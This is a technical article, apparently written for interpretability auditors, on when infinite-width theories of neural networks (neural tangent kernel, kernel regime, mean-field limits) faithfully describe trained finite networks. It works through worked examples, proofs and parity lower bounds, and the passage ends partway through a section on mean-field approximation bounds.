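# When infinite-width theories of neural networks faithfully explain trained finite networks

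## What an infinite-width explanation claims about a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. It computes in layers of simple units called neurons, and the width of a layer is the number of neurons in it. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network may be accurate but hard to explain, because its behavior depends on all of its weights together.

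One branch of theory deals with this by letting the width grow without bound. For suitable choices of starting weights and step sizes, the network then approaches a definite mathematical object, its infinite-width limit, whose equations don't include individual neurons. Physicists have long used this approach. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for an infinite number of particles and apply to real, finite amounts of gas.

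Explaining a trained network by an infinite-width limit means claiming that the limit's equations give the right answer about a finite network, with, say, 4,096 neurons in a layer. This claim may be true for one question about the network and false for another. The same network can also have several infinite-width limits, so an auditor, meaning anyone who has to establish how a particular trained network behaves, can't test the claim without knowing which limit it refers to.

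### A two-layer network

The standard example has a single hidden layer:

f(x) = N^(−γ) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), where the sum runs over the neurons i = 1, …, N.

The input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Neuron i has d input weights, written wᵢ. It multiplies each input number by the matching weight, adds up the products to get wᵢ·x, and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to the sum. The result, φ(wᵢ·x), is the neuron's activation. Common choices for φ are tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, and ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The network multiplies each neuron's activation by an output weight aᵢ and adds up the results for all N neurons. For an image of 784 pixels and N = 4,096, the network has 3,215,360 weights.

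Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, often the squared difference. Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and the learning rate sets the size of each step.

The remaining factor, N^(−γ), stops the output from growing as neurons are added. The network divides the sum by √N when γ = 1/2 and by N when γ = 1. The choice of γ determines what the neurons do during training.

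### One architecture, two limits

At the start of training, the output weights are random with mean zero, so the N terms largely cancel and their sum is of order √N. Dividing the sum by √N gives an output of order one, while dividing by N gives an output of order 1/√N, which goes to zero as the network widens.

If training must change the output by an amount of order one, and each neuron's term aᵢφ(wᵢ·x) shifts by δ in the helpful direction, the output changes by N × N^(−γ) × δ, so δ must be about N^(γ−1). Ignoring constants, δ is about 1/64 when γ = 1/2 and N = 4,096, but it is of order one at any width when γ = 1. So with γ = 1/2, a very wide network can learn its task while every neuron stays almost exactly where it began, whereas with γ = 1 the neurons have to move.

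Yu and Spiliopoulos (2020), in *Normalization effects on shallow neural networks and related asymptotic expansions*, proved this for γ strictly between 1/2 and 1 and presented the results alongside earlier theorems for the two endpoints. The learning rate must scale as N^(−2(1−γ)), which is 1/N at γ = 1/2 and constant at γ = 1. With this scaling, the population of neurons in the limit stays as it was at initialization when 1/2 ≤ γ < 1, and changes only when γ = 1. The range 1/2 ≤ γ < 1 is the kernel regime, also called lazy training, in which learning reduces to regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The case γ = 1 is the mean-field limit, which allows feature learning, a change in the hidden neurons that depends on the data. For networks with more layers, the maximal update parametrization (μP), a set of rules for scaling starting weights and learning rates with width,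 similarly preserves feature learning.

The sharp boundary at γ = 1 exists only in the infinite-width limit. At γ = 0.9, the theorem puts the network in the kernel regime, but with N = 4,096 the shift per neuron is about N^(−0.1), or 0.44, hardly less than at γ = 1. Reducing the shift to 0.01 would take 10^20 neurons. A theorem that is correct in the limit can therefore be a poor description of any network of practical size.

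The exponent γ describes a family of networks of growing width, but an auditor has one network, for which N^(−γ) is a constant. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024) illustrate this in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They widened the same width-64 network in two ways. Test loss rose with width under the kernel-regime scaling and fell under μP. The width-64 network therefore has two different infinite-width limits, and a statement about its "infinite-width limit" has no definite meaning unless it specifies the scaling.

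An auditor can measure how far a network's neurons moved during training. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment, first run by Chizat and co-workers, in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. Multiplying the output by 0.1 forces the neurons to grow and to cluster around the directions of the three neurons being imitated. With the same width and a multiplier of 30, they barely move, although the loss still falls. In *Mean field sequence*, an introduction for interpretability researchers, Dmitry and Lauren reject the question of which regime a real model is in, because the regimes exist only at infinite width. They prefer to ask which phenomena carry over to finite networks and from which limit. That seems right, and it means that an infinite-width explanation has to be justified separately for each phenomenon.

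The term "mean-field" has two meanings that are regularly confused. The mean-field limit is the γ = 1 limit just described. The mean-field approximation, a method physicists use for systems of many interacting parts, treats each neuron as independent, given the average effect of all the others. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) applies the approximation at finite width and warns against confusing the two. With γ = 1/2 and N going to infinity, the paper's mean-field theory becomes kernel regression, the opposite of what a reader who knows only the limit would expect from the name.

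### Two summaries that replace the list of neurons

An infinite-width theory has no use for a list of 4,096 neurons. Two objects take its place.

The kernel compares inputs. For two inputs x and x′ it is the average over neurons of the product of their activations:

K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ φ(wᵢ·x) φ(wᵢ·x′).

A large value means the hidden layer represents the two inputs as similar. For 1,000 inputs, the kernel is a table with 500,500 distinct entries, whatever the width. Each entry is an average, so it approaches a fixed value as N grows. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) states that, for networks in the mean-field or μP scaling, the kernels become deterministic at infinite width and the neurons become statistically independent of one another. In a deep network, each layer has its own kernel, and Huang and Deng (2026) show in *Deep Learning Theory through the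 Lens of Statistical Physics* how each layer's kernel determines the next layer's at initialization. The related neural tangent kernel uses gradients of the output instead of activations, and it governs training in the kernel regime.

The second summary is the distribution of neurons. Each neuron is a point with coordinates (a, w), so the hidden layer is a cloud of N points. The theory replaces the cloud by a smooth density ρ(a, w), and at γ = 1 the output becomes an integral over it, as Huang and Deng write:

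f(x) = ∫ a φ(w·x) ρ(a, w) da dw.

The distribution ρ determines the kernel K, but different distributions can give the same kernel. This can happen with only two neurons. In network A, the first neuron has activation 1 on x and 0 on x′, and the second has 0 on x and 1 on x′. In network B, the first neuron has activation 0.71 on both inputs, and the second has 0.71 on x and −0.71 on x′. Both networks have K(x, x) = K(x′, x′) = 0.5 and K(x, x′) = 0. Each neuron responds to only one input in A and to both inputs in B, but the kernel is the same. Mixing activations in this way leaves the kernel unchanged at any width.

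The distribution ρ also fails to capture some small groups of neurons. A group that makes up 1% of the neurons remains visible in ρ however wide the network becomes. But four neurons out of 4,096 are only about 0.1% of the distribution, and if the group stays at four while the width grows, its share goes to zero. Training can produce such small groups. In networks of 512 neurons, Göring and colleagues found that a few neurons learned the task while most stayed near their starting values.

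### Why an auditor would want such a summary

Dmitry and Lauren argue that auditors should care about infinite networks because every interpretation already relies on an idealization. Someone who claims to understand a mechanism in a network is claiming that the network behaves like a simpler model whose mechanism they understand. For sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that breaks activations down into a small number of active features, the simpler model comes from the mathematics of signal compression. An infinite-width limit is another such model. It is attractive because it comes with equations derived from the training procedure, so one can in principle calculate how wrong it is.

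The use of infinite-width theory rests on a widely shared belief, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a grid of points approximates a continuous fluid. They add that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it. The kind of theory they have in mind describes aggregate statistics and aims at accurate predictions for the average case rather than bounds for the worst case, but an auditor often needs worst-case bounds. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) seek guarantees that the details left out of a simplified description cannot change a chosen quantity by more than a stated amount, even when those details are improbable and potentially catastrophic. Whether an average-case theory can support any such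 guarantee depends on the quantity.

### A ladder of observables

An observable is any quantity one can compute from a trained network. The six below are ordered roughly by how much they average over, from most to least.

| Observable | How to compute it | What it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Mean loss on a test set | Inputs and neurons |
| Output on a given input | f(x) for a chosen x | Neurons |
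| Kernel | Mean product of activations on x and x′ | Neurons |
| Distribution of neurons | Share of neurons with (a, w) in a given region | Neurons, region by region |
| Effect of removing one neuron | f(x) with and without neuron j | Nothing |
| Probability of a rare output | Share of inputs on which f(x) crosses a threshold | Inputs, of which very few matter |

An infinite-width theory can match a network's average error without matching its individual outputs, and it can match those outputs without matching the network's internal representations. For example, two classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of inputs have the same average error, but if they make their mistakes on different inputs, they disagree on 10% of inputs. Atanasov and colleagues therefore checked the loss, the individual logits (the raw scores a network assigns to each possible answer) and the internal representations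 separately when they compared networks of different widths.

The scaling also determines whether the theory predicts a distribution of outputs or a single output for a given input. At γ = 1/2, the randomness in the starting output does not vanish as width grows, so the limit is a random function. Two very wide networks that differ only in their random start can still disagree on an input outside the training set, and the theory gives a probability distribution for the output there. At γ = 1, the limit is a single function, and Yu and Spiliopoulos give the typical deviation from it as 1/√N, or about 1/64 of the natural scale for 4,096 neurons.

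Rare outputs are the hardest case. Suppose a network misbehaves when some score exceeds 5, and we model the score over all inputs as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predicted probability of misbehaviour is then about 2.9 in ten million. If the true standard deviation is 1.05, the probability is about 9.6 in ten million, more than three times as high, yet nobody would notice a 5% error in the standard deviation from the average loss. The calculation also assumes that the distribution has the right shape far out in its tail, where there is almost no data to confirm it.

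### What it means for a limit to be faithful

These examples suggest defining an infinite-width limit as faithful for an observable, under a given training recipe, if it predicts the observable's value in the trained network to within a stated tolerance, and does so for a reason that also holds in the network. The recipe includes the width, the scaling, the data, the learning rate and the length of training. Since the starting weights are random, a complete claim of faithfulness also includes the share of random starts for which the tolerance holds.

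The tolerance for error is part of the claim. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that one can only interpret a network at a given level of precision and by a given metric, and that both depend on what the interpreter wants to do. A coarse account is enough for monitoring a chatbot for crude failures, but a guarantee about a critical system needs a much finer one. Greenspan and colleagues likewise judge a simplified description against chosen observables and an "error budget".

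The clause about reasons separates matching behaviour from matching mechanism, because equal outputs are weak evidence of the same mechanism. Yu and Spiliopoulos show that in the limit, under mild conditions on the data and the activation function, networks with any γ from 1/2 up to but not including 1 fit their training examples perfectly. Networks with moving neurons can fit them too, so a perfect fit doesn't show whether the neurons moved. *A Mathematical Philosophy* therefore defines a stronger sense of faithfulness, in which an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. An infinite-width limit can meet this standard for the kernel of each layer or for the distribution of neurons, but not for individual neurons, because it has no counterpart to, say, the network's 17th neuron.

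Networks that match even at that level can still have different mechanisms. Suppose network A from the earlier example has output weights 1 and 0, and network B has 0.71 and 0.71. With γ = 1, both networks output 0.5 on x and 0 on x′, and their kernels are equal. If we delete the first neuron in each, network A outputs 0 on both inputs, while network B outputs 0.25 on x and −0.25 on x′. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a similar problem for interpretability in general. It finds that many incompatible explanations of one behaviour can coexist even when each of them predicts the behaviour and passes causal tests on the network's internal states. The paper also considers the pragmatic reply that uniqueness hardly matters so long as an explanation predicts well or helps to control the network. That reply is good enough for an auditor under the conditions the tests cover, but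 if somebody prunes the network or trains it further, the result depends on the mechanism.

### Removing one neuron

The effect of deleting a neuron is the one item on the ladder that a few lines of algebra can settle, given a premise. Take γ = 1, so that the output is an average over neurons, and suppose that no term aᵢφ(wᵢ·x) is ever larger than B in absolute value. Deleting neuron j and leaving everything else alone changes the output by

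|aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x)| / N ≤ B/N.

With B = 1 and N = 4,096, deleting one neuron changes the output by at most 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. Dividing by the new number of neurons, 4,095, roughly doubles this bound. Deleting any 41 neurons, 1% of the layer, changes the output by at most about 0.01. Under γ = 1/2, the bound for a single neuron is B/√N, here 1/64 or about 0.016, which shrinks much more slowly with width.

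This is a worst-case result that holds for every neuron and every input. It also means we can describe the network without tracking individual neurons. If deleting a neuron hardly disturbs the rest, we can treat the rest as a fixed background to which that neuron responds, then require the responses of all the neurons to add up to that background. Dmitry and Lauren tested this on a wide two-layer network with two-dimensional inputs. They trained 2,048 new neurons separately against the background of the trained network, then combined them. The new cloud of neurons had the same shape as the old one, and the combined network had a very similar loss. When they used the wrong background, the new neurons did not line up with it.

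The calculation depends on B because it assumes that no neuron's term is exceptionally large. Theorems about the limit make similar assumptions. Yu and Spiliopoulos, for example, require a bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU, and starting output weights within a fixed range. If one neuron's term grows in proportion to N, its share of the output does not shrink, and the whole result may depend on that neuron even though the output is an average over all of them. Whether trained networks contain such outlier neurons has to be measured. An auditor can compute |aᵢφ(wᵢ·x)| for every neuron over many inputs and compare the largest value with N times the tolerance. For 4,096 neurons and a tolerance of 0.01, a single term above 41 breaks the bound. With ReLU, the check covers only the inputs tested, because a neuron's activation can grow in proportion to the size of the input.

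## Proofs about networks that behave like a fixed kernel

In the kernel regime, the whole course of training has an exact solution at infinite width, and mathematicians have proved bounds on how far a finite network can stray from it. The derivation starts from the two-layer network with γ = 1/2,

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x),

whose weights all start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.

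### Random wide layers give Gaussian outputs

Before training, f(x) is a sum of N independent terms with mean zero, divided by √N, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal when N is large. The same holds jointly for the outputs on several inputs. In the limit, the untrained network is therefore a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. It is usually called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). Its mean is zero, and the covariance of f(x) and f(x′) is the limit of the kernel K(x, x′), the average product of the neurons' activations on the two inputs.

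For deeper networks, Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, derive each layer's kernel from the kernel of the layer below. Leaving out biases and constant factors, the rule is

K_l(x, x′) = E[φ(u) φ(v)],

where u and v are normal variables whose variances and covariance come from the kernel of layer l − 1. For ReLU the expectation has a simple formula, which shows that random layers make inputs look more alike. Two perpendicular inputs start with correlation 0, and their correlation is 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two.

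The NNGP also describes very wide networks when gradient descent changes only the output weights. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) shows that networks trained this way are samples from the Bayesian posterior of this Gaussian process. Training all the weights involves a different kernel.

### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose the output on a training example xⱼ is too low. A gradient step on that example moves every weight in proportion to its influence on f(xⱼ). These movements also change the output on any other input x, by an amount proportional to

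Θ(x, xⱼ) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θ) (∂f(xⱼ)/∂θ), where the sum runs over all weights θ.

This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). In the two-layer network, the derivative of f(x) with respect to aᵢ is φ(wᵢ·x)/√N, and the derivative with respect to wᵢ is aᵢφ′(wᵢ·x)x/√N, where φ′ is the slope of φ. Multiplying and adding gives

Θ(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ [φ(wᵢ·x) φ(wᵢ·x′) + aᵢ² φ′(wᵢ·x) φ′(wᵢ·x′) x·x′].

The NTK is therefore an average over neurons. The neurons are independent at initialization, so by the law of large numbers the average approaches a fixed value as the number of neurons N grows. It typically deviates from that value by an amount of order 1/√N, or about 0.01 for N = 10,000. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022) work through this example in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and trace the general theorem to Jacot and colleagues, who introduced the NTK in 2018.

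*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves a bound for ReLU networks of depth L. If every layer has at least on the order of (L⁶/ε⁴) log(L/δ) neurons, then for any two inputs the NTK at initialization is within (L + 1)ε of its infinite-width limit, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a fixed total error, this width grows roughly as the tenth power of the depth. It is sufficient but may be far larger than necessary.

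### Small movements that add up

With N = 10,000, the derivative of the output with respect to a single weight is about 1/√N = 0.01. To correct an output error of order 1, each weight has to move by about 0.01. Each movement then changes the output by about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and 10,000 such changes add up to 1 because gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error. If the weights moved by the same amount in random directions, the changes would mostly cancel, and the output would change by only about 0.01.

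The same movements barely affect the kernel. Each activation changes by about 0.01, so an average over activations changes by at most about 0.01. The network can therefore learn a new function while its features, and the kernel that governs its learning, stay nearly unchanged.

Because the weights move so little, one can replace the network by its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

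f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σ (∂f₀(x)/∂θ) (θ − θ₀).

This is linearized training. The approximation is linear in the weights but nonlinear in the input x. Its error comes from the squares of the weights' movements. Each neuron contributes about 0.01 × 0.01², so 10,000 neurons contribute about 0.01 in total.

This estimate assumes that the weights stop moving after a distance of 0.01, and proving that takes some care because the argument is circular. The kernel stays constant if the weights move little, the weights move little if the error disappears quickly, and the error disappears quickly if the kernel stays constant. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, avoids this circularity by considering the first moment at which the kernel could leave a narrow band around its starting value. Until then, the error falls exponentially, so each neuron moves a total distance of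 at most order 1/√N. With enough neurons, that is too little to push the kernel out of the band, so the kernel stays inside it throughout training. Lean, a proof language in which a computer checks every step, has verified the whole argument for two-layer tanh networks.

The kernel can be even more stable than the proofs guarantee. When Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits, the relative change in the NTK shrank almost as fast as 1/N. One reason, visible in the two-layer formula, is that neurons with positive and negative output weights move in opposite directions, so their effects on the average largely cancel.

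"Frozen features" is therefore accurate for each neuron and for the kernel, but not for the hidden layer as a whole. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) reports experiments in which the changes in individual activations vanish as width grows, but their combined size does not. For example, if 10,000 activations each change by 0.01, the vector of activations moves a distance of √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. That is only 1% of the vector's length of about 100, but the shift is in the direction of the output weights, so it affects the network's output. St-Arnaud and colleagues conclude that the usual division into "lazy" and "feature learning" regimes may be too simple. The division still holds for an auditor who wants to know what individual neurons or the kernel came to represent.

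### The solution in closed form

Let X be the list of m training inputs, y the list of their labels, and Θ the m × m table of NTK values between training inputs. Θ(x, X) is the row of NTK values between x and each training input. With squared loss and very small steps, the outputs obey

df_t(x)/dt = −η Θ(x, X) (f_t(X) − y),

where η is the learning rate. If Θ changed during training, this equation would be hard to solve. With a constant Θ it is linear, and Lee and colleagues write out the solution:

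f_t(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηΘt)) (y − f₀(X)).

As t grows, the exponential vanishes. On a training input the output then equals the label, and on any other input it is

f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

Apart from the starting function f₀, this is kernel regression, a much older method that predicts from similarities to the training examples.

To see what the exponential does, suppose two training inputs each have an NTK value of 1 with themselves and 0.8 with each other. The table Θ then has two special directions, called eigenvectors: the sum of the two outputs, with eigenvalue 1.8, and their difference, with eigenvalue 0.2. The error in the sum shrinks as e^(−1.8ηt) and the error in the difference as e^(−0.2ηt), so the network learns what the inputs have in common nine times as fast as it learns to tell them apart. At ηt = 5, about 0.01% of the error in the sum remains,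 compared with 37% of the error in the difference.

Since f₀ is Gaussian and the solution is linear in f₀, the trained outputs are also Gaussian, and we can calculate their mean and spread over random starts. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks of width 8,192 on 128 examples, and the mean and spread of the outputs closely matched the formulas throughout training. Unlike training the output weights alone, training all the weights doesn't generally give samples from a Bayesian posterior, so an auditor shouldn't interpret the spread as posterior uncertainty.

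### What the theorems require

The derivation puts the factor 1/√N in front of the sum, but most practical code builds it into the size of the starting weights. Both versions start with the same function but train differently. Golikov and colleagues show that in the usual version the NTK grows in proportion to N, so the theory applies only if the learning rate falls as 1/N as the network widens.

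The theorem of Lee and colleagues also requires the learning rate to stay below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Θ. In the two-input example, this limit is 1. λ_min must be positive, which it isn't if, for example, the same input appears twice. The closed-form solution depends on squared loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, some outputs keep growing late in training, and Lee and colleagues report that the linear approximation can become much worse then.

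The most demanding condition is on width relative to the number of training examples. For tanh networks and a 99% success probability, Zhu's theorem requires at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ neurons for 16 training examples in 8 dimensions, and at least 10¹⁶ for 32 examples in 16 dimensions. Only about 10⁸ of these neurons are needed to bring the kernel close to its limit at initialization, and the rest are needed to keep it there. The required width grows roughly as m⁴/λ₀⁴, where λ₀ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel.

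These numbers are so large because the estimate of 0.01 per weight left out constants. With N = 10,000 and 16 examples, Zhu's bound on the movement of a neuron is about 30, which is no restriction. Real networks do much better than this worst case. Lee and colleagues saw close agreement with the linear model at width 2,048 and 256 examples. The theorem doesn't guarantee this agreement, though, so an auditor who wants to treat such a network as being in the kernel regime has to measure how far its weights and kernel moved.

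Depth adds another condition, because finite-width corrections grow with the ratio of depth to width. If width goes to infinity first and then depth, the trained network's prediction at a new input no longer depends on the training data. St-Arnaud and colleagues show that increasing depth and stopping time as the dataset grows avoids this collapse.

### What they guarantee for each observable

When the conditions hold, the theorems and the scaling argument give the following for a network with γ = 1/2.

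| Observable | Guarantee in the kernel regime |
|---|---|
| Average loss | Training loss falls exponentially, and test loss matches that of kernel regression |
| Output on a given input | Within ε of kernel regression, with probability at least 1 − δ over random starts |
| Kernel | Changes by at most order 1/√N during training |
| Distribution of neurons | Stays at its random starting distribution |
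| Effect of removing one neuron | Of order 1/√N, and almost entirely random |
| Probability of a rare output | Close to that of kernel regression, if δ is small enough |

Arora and colleagues proved the guarantee for single outputs. Their proof covers deep ReLU networks with a small multiplier on the output and a width polynomial in the number of examples and other quantities. The guarantee holds for an input chosen independently of the random initial weights, and it extends to an exponentially large list of test inputs if the list is also independent of those weights. It doesn't cover inputs that an attacker finds by inspecting the trained network and searching for failures.

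The result is surprisingly strong for rare outputs on ordinary inputs, because the required width depends on δ only through its logarithm. If δ = 10⁻¹¹, the network misses the kernel prediction by more than ε on at most a 10⁻¹¹ share of inputs, averaged over random starts. In at least 99% of starts, this share is therefore below 10⁻⁹, which is small enough to study failures that occur a few times in ten million. The tolerance ε also matters, but shifting a threshold of five standard deviations by 0.01 changes a normal tail by only about 5%. In this regime, an infinite-width theory can therefore predict rare failures in principle. The practical obstacles are the width the theorem requires and the need to know the tail of the kernel predictor itself.

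With N = 10,000, deleting a typical neuron changes the output by about 0.01. But training changed that neuron's term aᵢφ(wᵢ·x) by only about 1%, so the learned part of the effect is about 0.0001. Deleting neurons one by one to find out what each has learned would therefore mostly measure the effect of their random initial weights.

### What fixed kernels can't learn cheaply

A kernel that stays constant can't adapt to the task, which is provably a disadvantage on some tasks. The standard example is parity. Each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the numbers in k positions that the learner isn't told. With k = 2, the label is 1 if the two numbers are equal and −1 if they differ.

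The lower bound rests on a fact stated in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022): different parities are orthogonal. If the inputs are uniformly random, the product of two different parities is 1 exactly as often as −1, so its average is zero. Now consider kernel regression on m examples, starting from an output of zero. Its predictor always has the form

f(x) = c₁Θ(x, x₁) + … + c_mΘ(x, x_m).

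The labels affect only the coefficients c₁, …, c_m. The training inputs fix the m functions Θ(x, xⱼ), and these inputs carry no information about which positions count. So the learner commits itself to an m-dimensional space of functions before it sees a single label, while the target may be any of C(d, k) mutually perpendicular functions, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of d. An m-dimensional space can't lie close to many perpendicular directions. By Bessel's inequality, the squared lengths of all the targets' projections onto it add up to at most m. Averaged over the possible targets, therefore,

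mean squared error ≥ 1 − m/C(d, k).

Always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. For d = 100 and k = 5 there are 75,287,520 possible targets, so halving that error takes at least 37.6 million examples. Stopping training early doesn't help, since the predictor stays in the same space. No target is easier than the others, because the NTK of a fully connected network is symmetric in the input positions, so the bound applies to the expected error on every target. Yet about k log d examples are enough in principle to identify the positions. If k grows with d, the number of examples the kernel needs grows faster than any polynomial in d. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) likewise states that kernel methods need super-polynomially many samples on parities that small networks can compute.

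Even when a network can compute a parity, learning it by gradient descent on uniform inputs takes many examples, as it does for kernel methods. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, prove that a variant of stochastic gradient descent learns parities with about d^(k−1) examples, ignoring logarithms, and a number of neurons exponential in k but independent of d. For fixed k, the kernel bound is of order d^k, so the proven saving in data is about one factor of d. The saving in size is much larger. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) cites a lower bound of d^Ω(k) on the number of dimensions that kernel methods need, so the exponent grows at least in proportion to k.

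The gap becomes dramatic when the inputs contain a hint. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, mixed uniform inputs with others whose statistics leak which positions matter. Moving neurons can pick up the hint and turn towards those positions, but a fixed kernel has no way to do so. The exact result, as given in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021), uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is 1 for a predictor that always outputs 0:

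- Any kernel method whose dimension and norm (the size of its coefficients) are both at most polynomial in d has a hinge loss of at least 1/3.
- Regularized gradient descent on a two-layer network of polynomial width, whose activation function is ReLU6 (a ReLU capped at 6), reaches a hinge loss of 1/poly(d) in polynomially many steps.

The claim that fixed kernels need far more data than small trained networks is well supported, but the cleanest theorem about it is this lower bound, which applies to the kernel method's dimension and norm, not the number of examples. The projection argument doesn't turn it into a bound on data, because here the training inputs themselves reveal something about the target. For the network, *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* shows that polynomially many examples are enough in a closely related problem.

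The uniform bound can also be used to test whether a trained network acted as a fixed kernel. If a fully connected network learns a parity of 5 out of 100 positions from a million uniform examples, it can't have been acting as one, because any such predictor would have had an expected error of at least 0.98.

### What an auditor can read from the theory

When its conditions hold, the kernel regime gives an unusually complete account of which training examples drive a prediction. The row Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹ contains one number per training example, equal to the change in the final output on x if that example's label rose by 1. If a new input x has NTK values of 0.8 and 0.6 with the two training inputs used earlier, these numbers are 0.89 and −0.11. The second example has a slightly negative influence even though x resembles it, because x is a little less similar to it than their shared similarity to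 the first example would suggest. A list of the most similar training examples, which is a common way to explain a prediction, would not show this negative influence.

The network learns patterns with large eigenvalues of Θ first, so stopping training early leaves those with small eigenvalues only partly learned. In the two-input example, an auditor could predict that a network stopped at ηt = 5 would treat the two inputs too much alike. The calculation is direct but takes a lot of computation. Golikov and colleagues put the practical limit for the straightforward method at about 10,000 training examples, and larger datasets require major optimizations.

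The theory can't explain learned internal features. It explains a prediction by similarity to training examples, measured by a kernel that the random initial network fixes before training begins. In the infinite-width limit, the neurons have the same distribution after training as before, so a statement such as "this layer came to represent the sentiment of a sentence" has no counterpart. If an auditor finds good evidence that training created such a feature, the kernel must have changed too, and the theory's explanation is no longer justified, including any influence scores or learning orders computed from the starting kernel.

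## Proofs about networks whose neurons keep learning

In the mean-field limit (γ = 1), each neuron moves by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, so no fixed kernel describes training. The proofs instead track the distribution of neurons, ρ(a, w), as it changes. They show that wide networks stay close to this distribution, though most of the guarantees weaken quickly as training goes on. Another theorem, for Bayesian learning, concerns which tasks an infinitely wide network can learn.

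### How the distribution of neurons moves

The network is again f(x) = (1/N) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), and training uses squared loss on one example (x, y) at a time. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, write the update of neuron i as

θᵢ ← θᵢ + 2s (y − f(x)) ∇[aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)],

where θᵢ = (aᵢ, wᵢ) and s is the step size. The factor y − f(x) is the error of the whole network and is the same for every neuron. The gradient depends only on the neuron's own weights. Neurons therefore influence one another only through the network's output.

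With many neurons and small steps, the updates average out to a smooth motion. Each neuron slides downhill on the function

Ψ(θ; ρ) = −E[(y − f(x)) a φ(w·x)],

which is low for neurons whose contribution would reduce the remaining error. The distribution then obeys

∂ρ/∂t = 2 ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ(θ; ρ)).

This equation describes a fluid carried by a current, and it doesn't contain the width N. Training moves neurons without creating or destroying any, and the current depends on the fluid itself because f depends on ρ.

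The kernel regime is the early part of this motion. At every moment, the error shrinks as it would in kernel learning, with the NTK of the current neurons as the kernel. Mei and colleagues multiply the output by a factor α and show that the neurons then move 1/α times as fast, relative to the time the network needs to reduce its error. The kernel changes as the neurons move, but if α is large enough, the network finishes learning before the kernel has changed much.

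### Independent neurons with a joint result

Before training, the neurons are independent random draws. Training couples them, but each one contributes only 1/N of the output, so as N grows, any fixed number of neurons behave like independent draws from the current distribution ρ. Mathematicians call this "propagation of chaos" because the initial independence ("chaos") persists over time.

It may seem that independent neurons can't compute anything that takes several neurons together. A small example shows why they can. Let the input be two numbers, each 1 or −1, and let the target be their product x₁x₂. No single ReLU neuron computes this, but four kinds of neuron do when each makes up a quarter of the layer:

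| Input weights w | Output weight a | Active only on |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | 2 | (−1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | −2 | (1, −1) |
| (−1, 1) | −2 | (−1, 1) |

Suppose a network averages 4,096 neurons drawn independently from these four kinds. On the input (1, 1), each neuron contributes 4 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0, so the network's output has mean 1 and standard deviation √3/64, or about 0.027. The network computes the product even though its neurons are drawn independently, because the distribution contains all four kinds in the right proportions.

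The shared error produces these proportions during training. If the fourth kind were missing, the output on (−1, 1) would be 0 instead of −1. Training would then lower the output weight of every neuron that is active on this input until the output reached −1. The neurons are independent only given the distribution, which results from their interaction.

An auditor can therefore learn about the whole layer from a random sample of neurons. A sample of 100 estimates the share of any kind of neuron to within about 5 percentage points (one standard deviation). But the theorem applies to a fixed number of neurons as the layer gets wider, so it doesn't imply that all 4,096 are exactly independent. The small remaining correlations affect the fluctuations around the limit, which the next section calculates.

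### How many neurons the approximation needs

Mei and colleagues bound the difference between the loss of a finite network and the loss of the limit. If the output weights stay fixed and only the input weights learn, the difference up to time T is, with probability at least 1 − e^(−z²), at most

K e^(KT) (√(log N) + z)/√N + K e^(KT) (√(D + log N) + z) √ε.

Here ε is the step size, T is the number of steps times ε, and D is the number of weights per neuron. The constant K depends on how smooth and bounded the activation function and the data are, but not on D.

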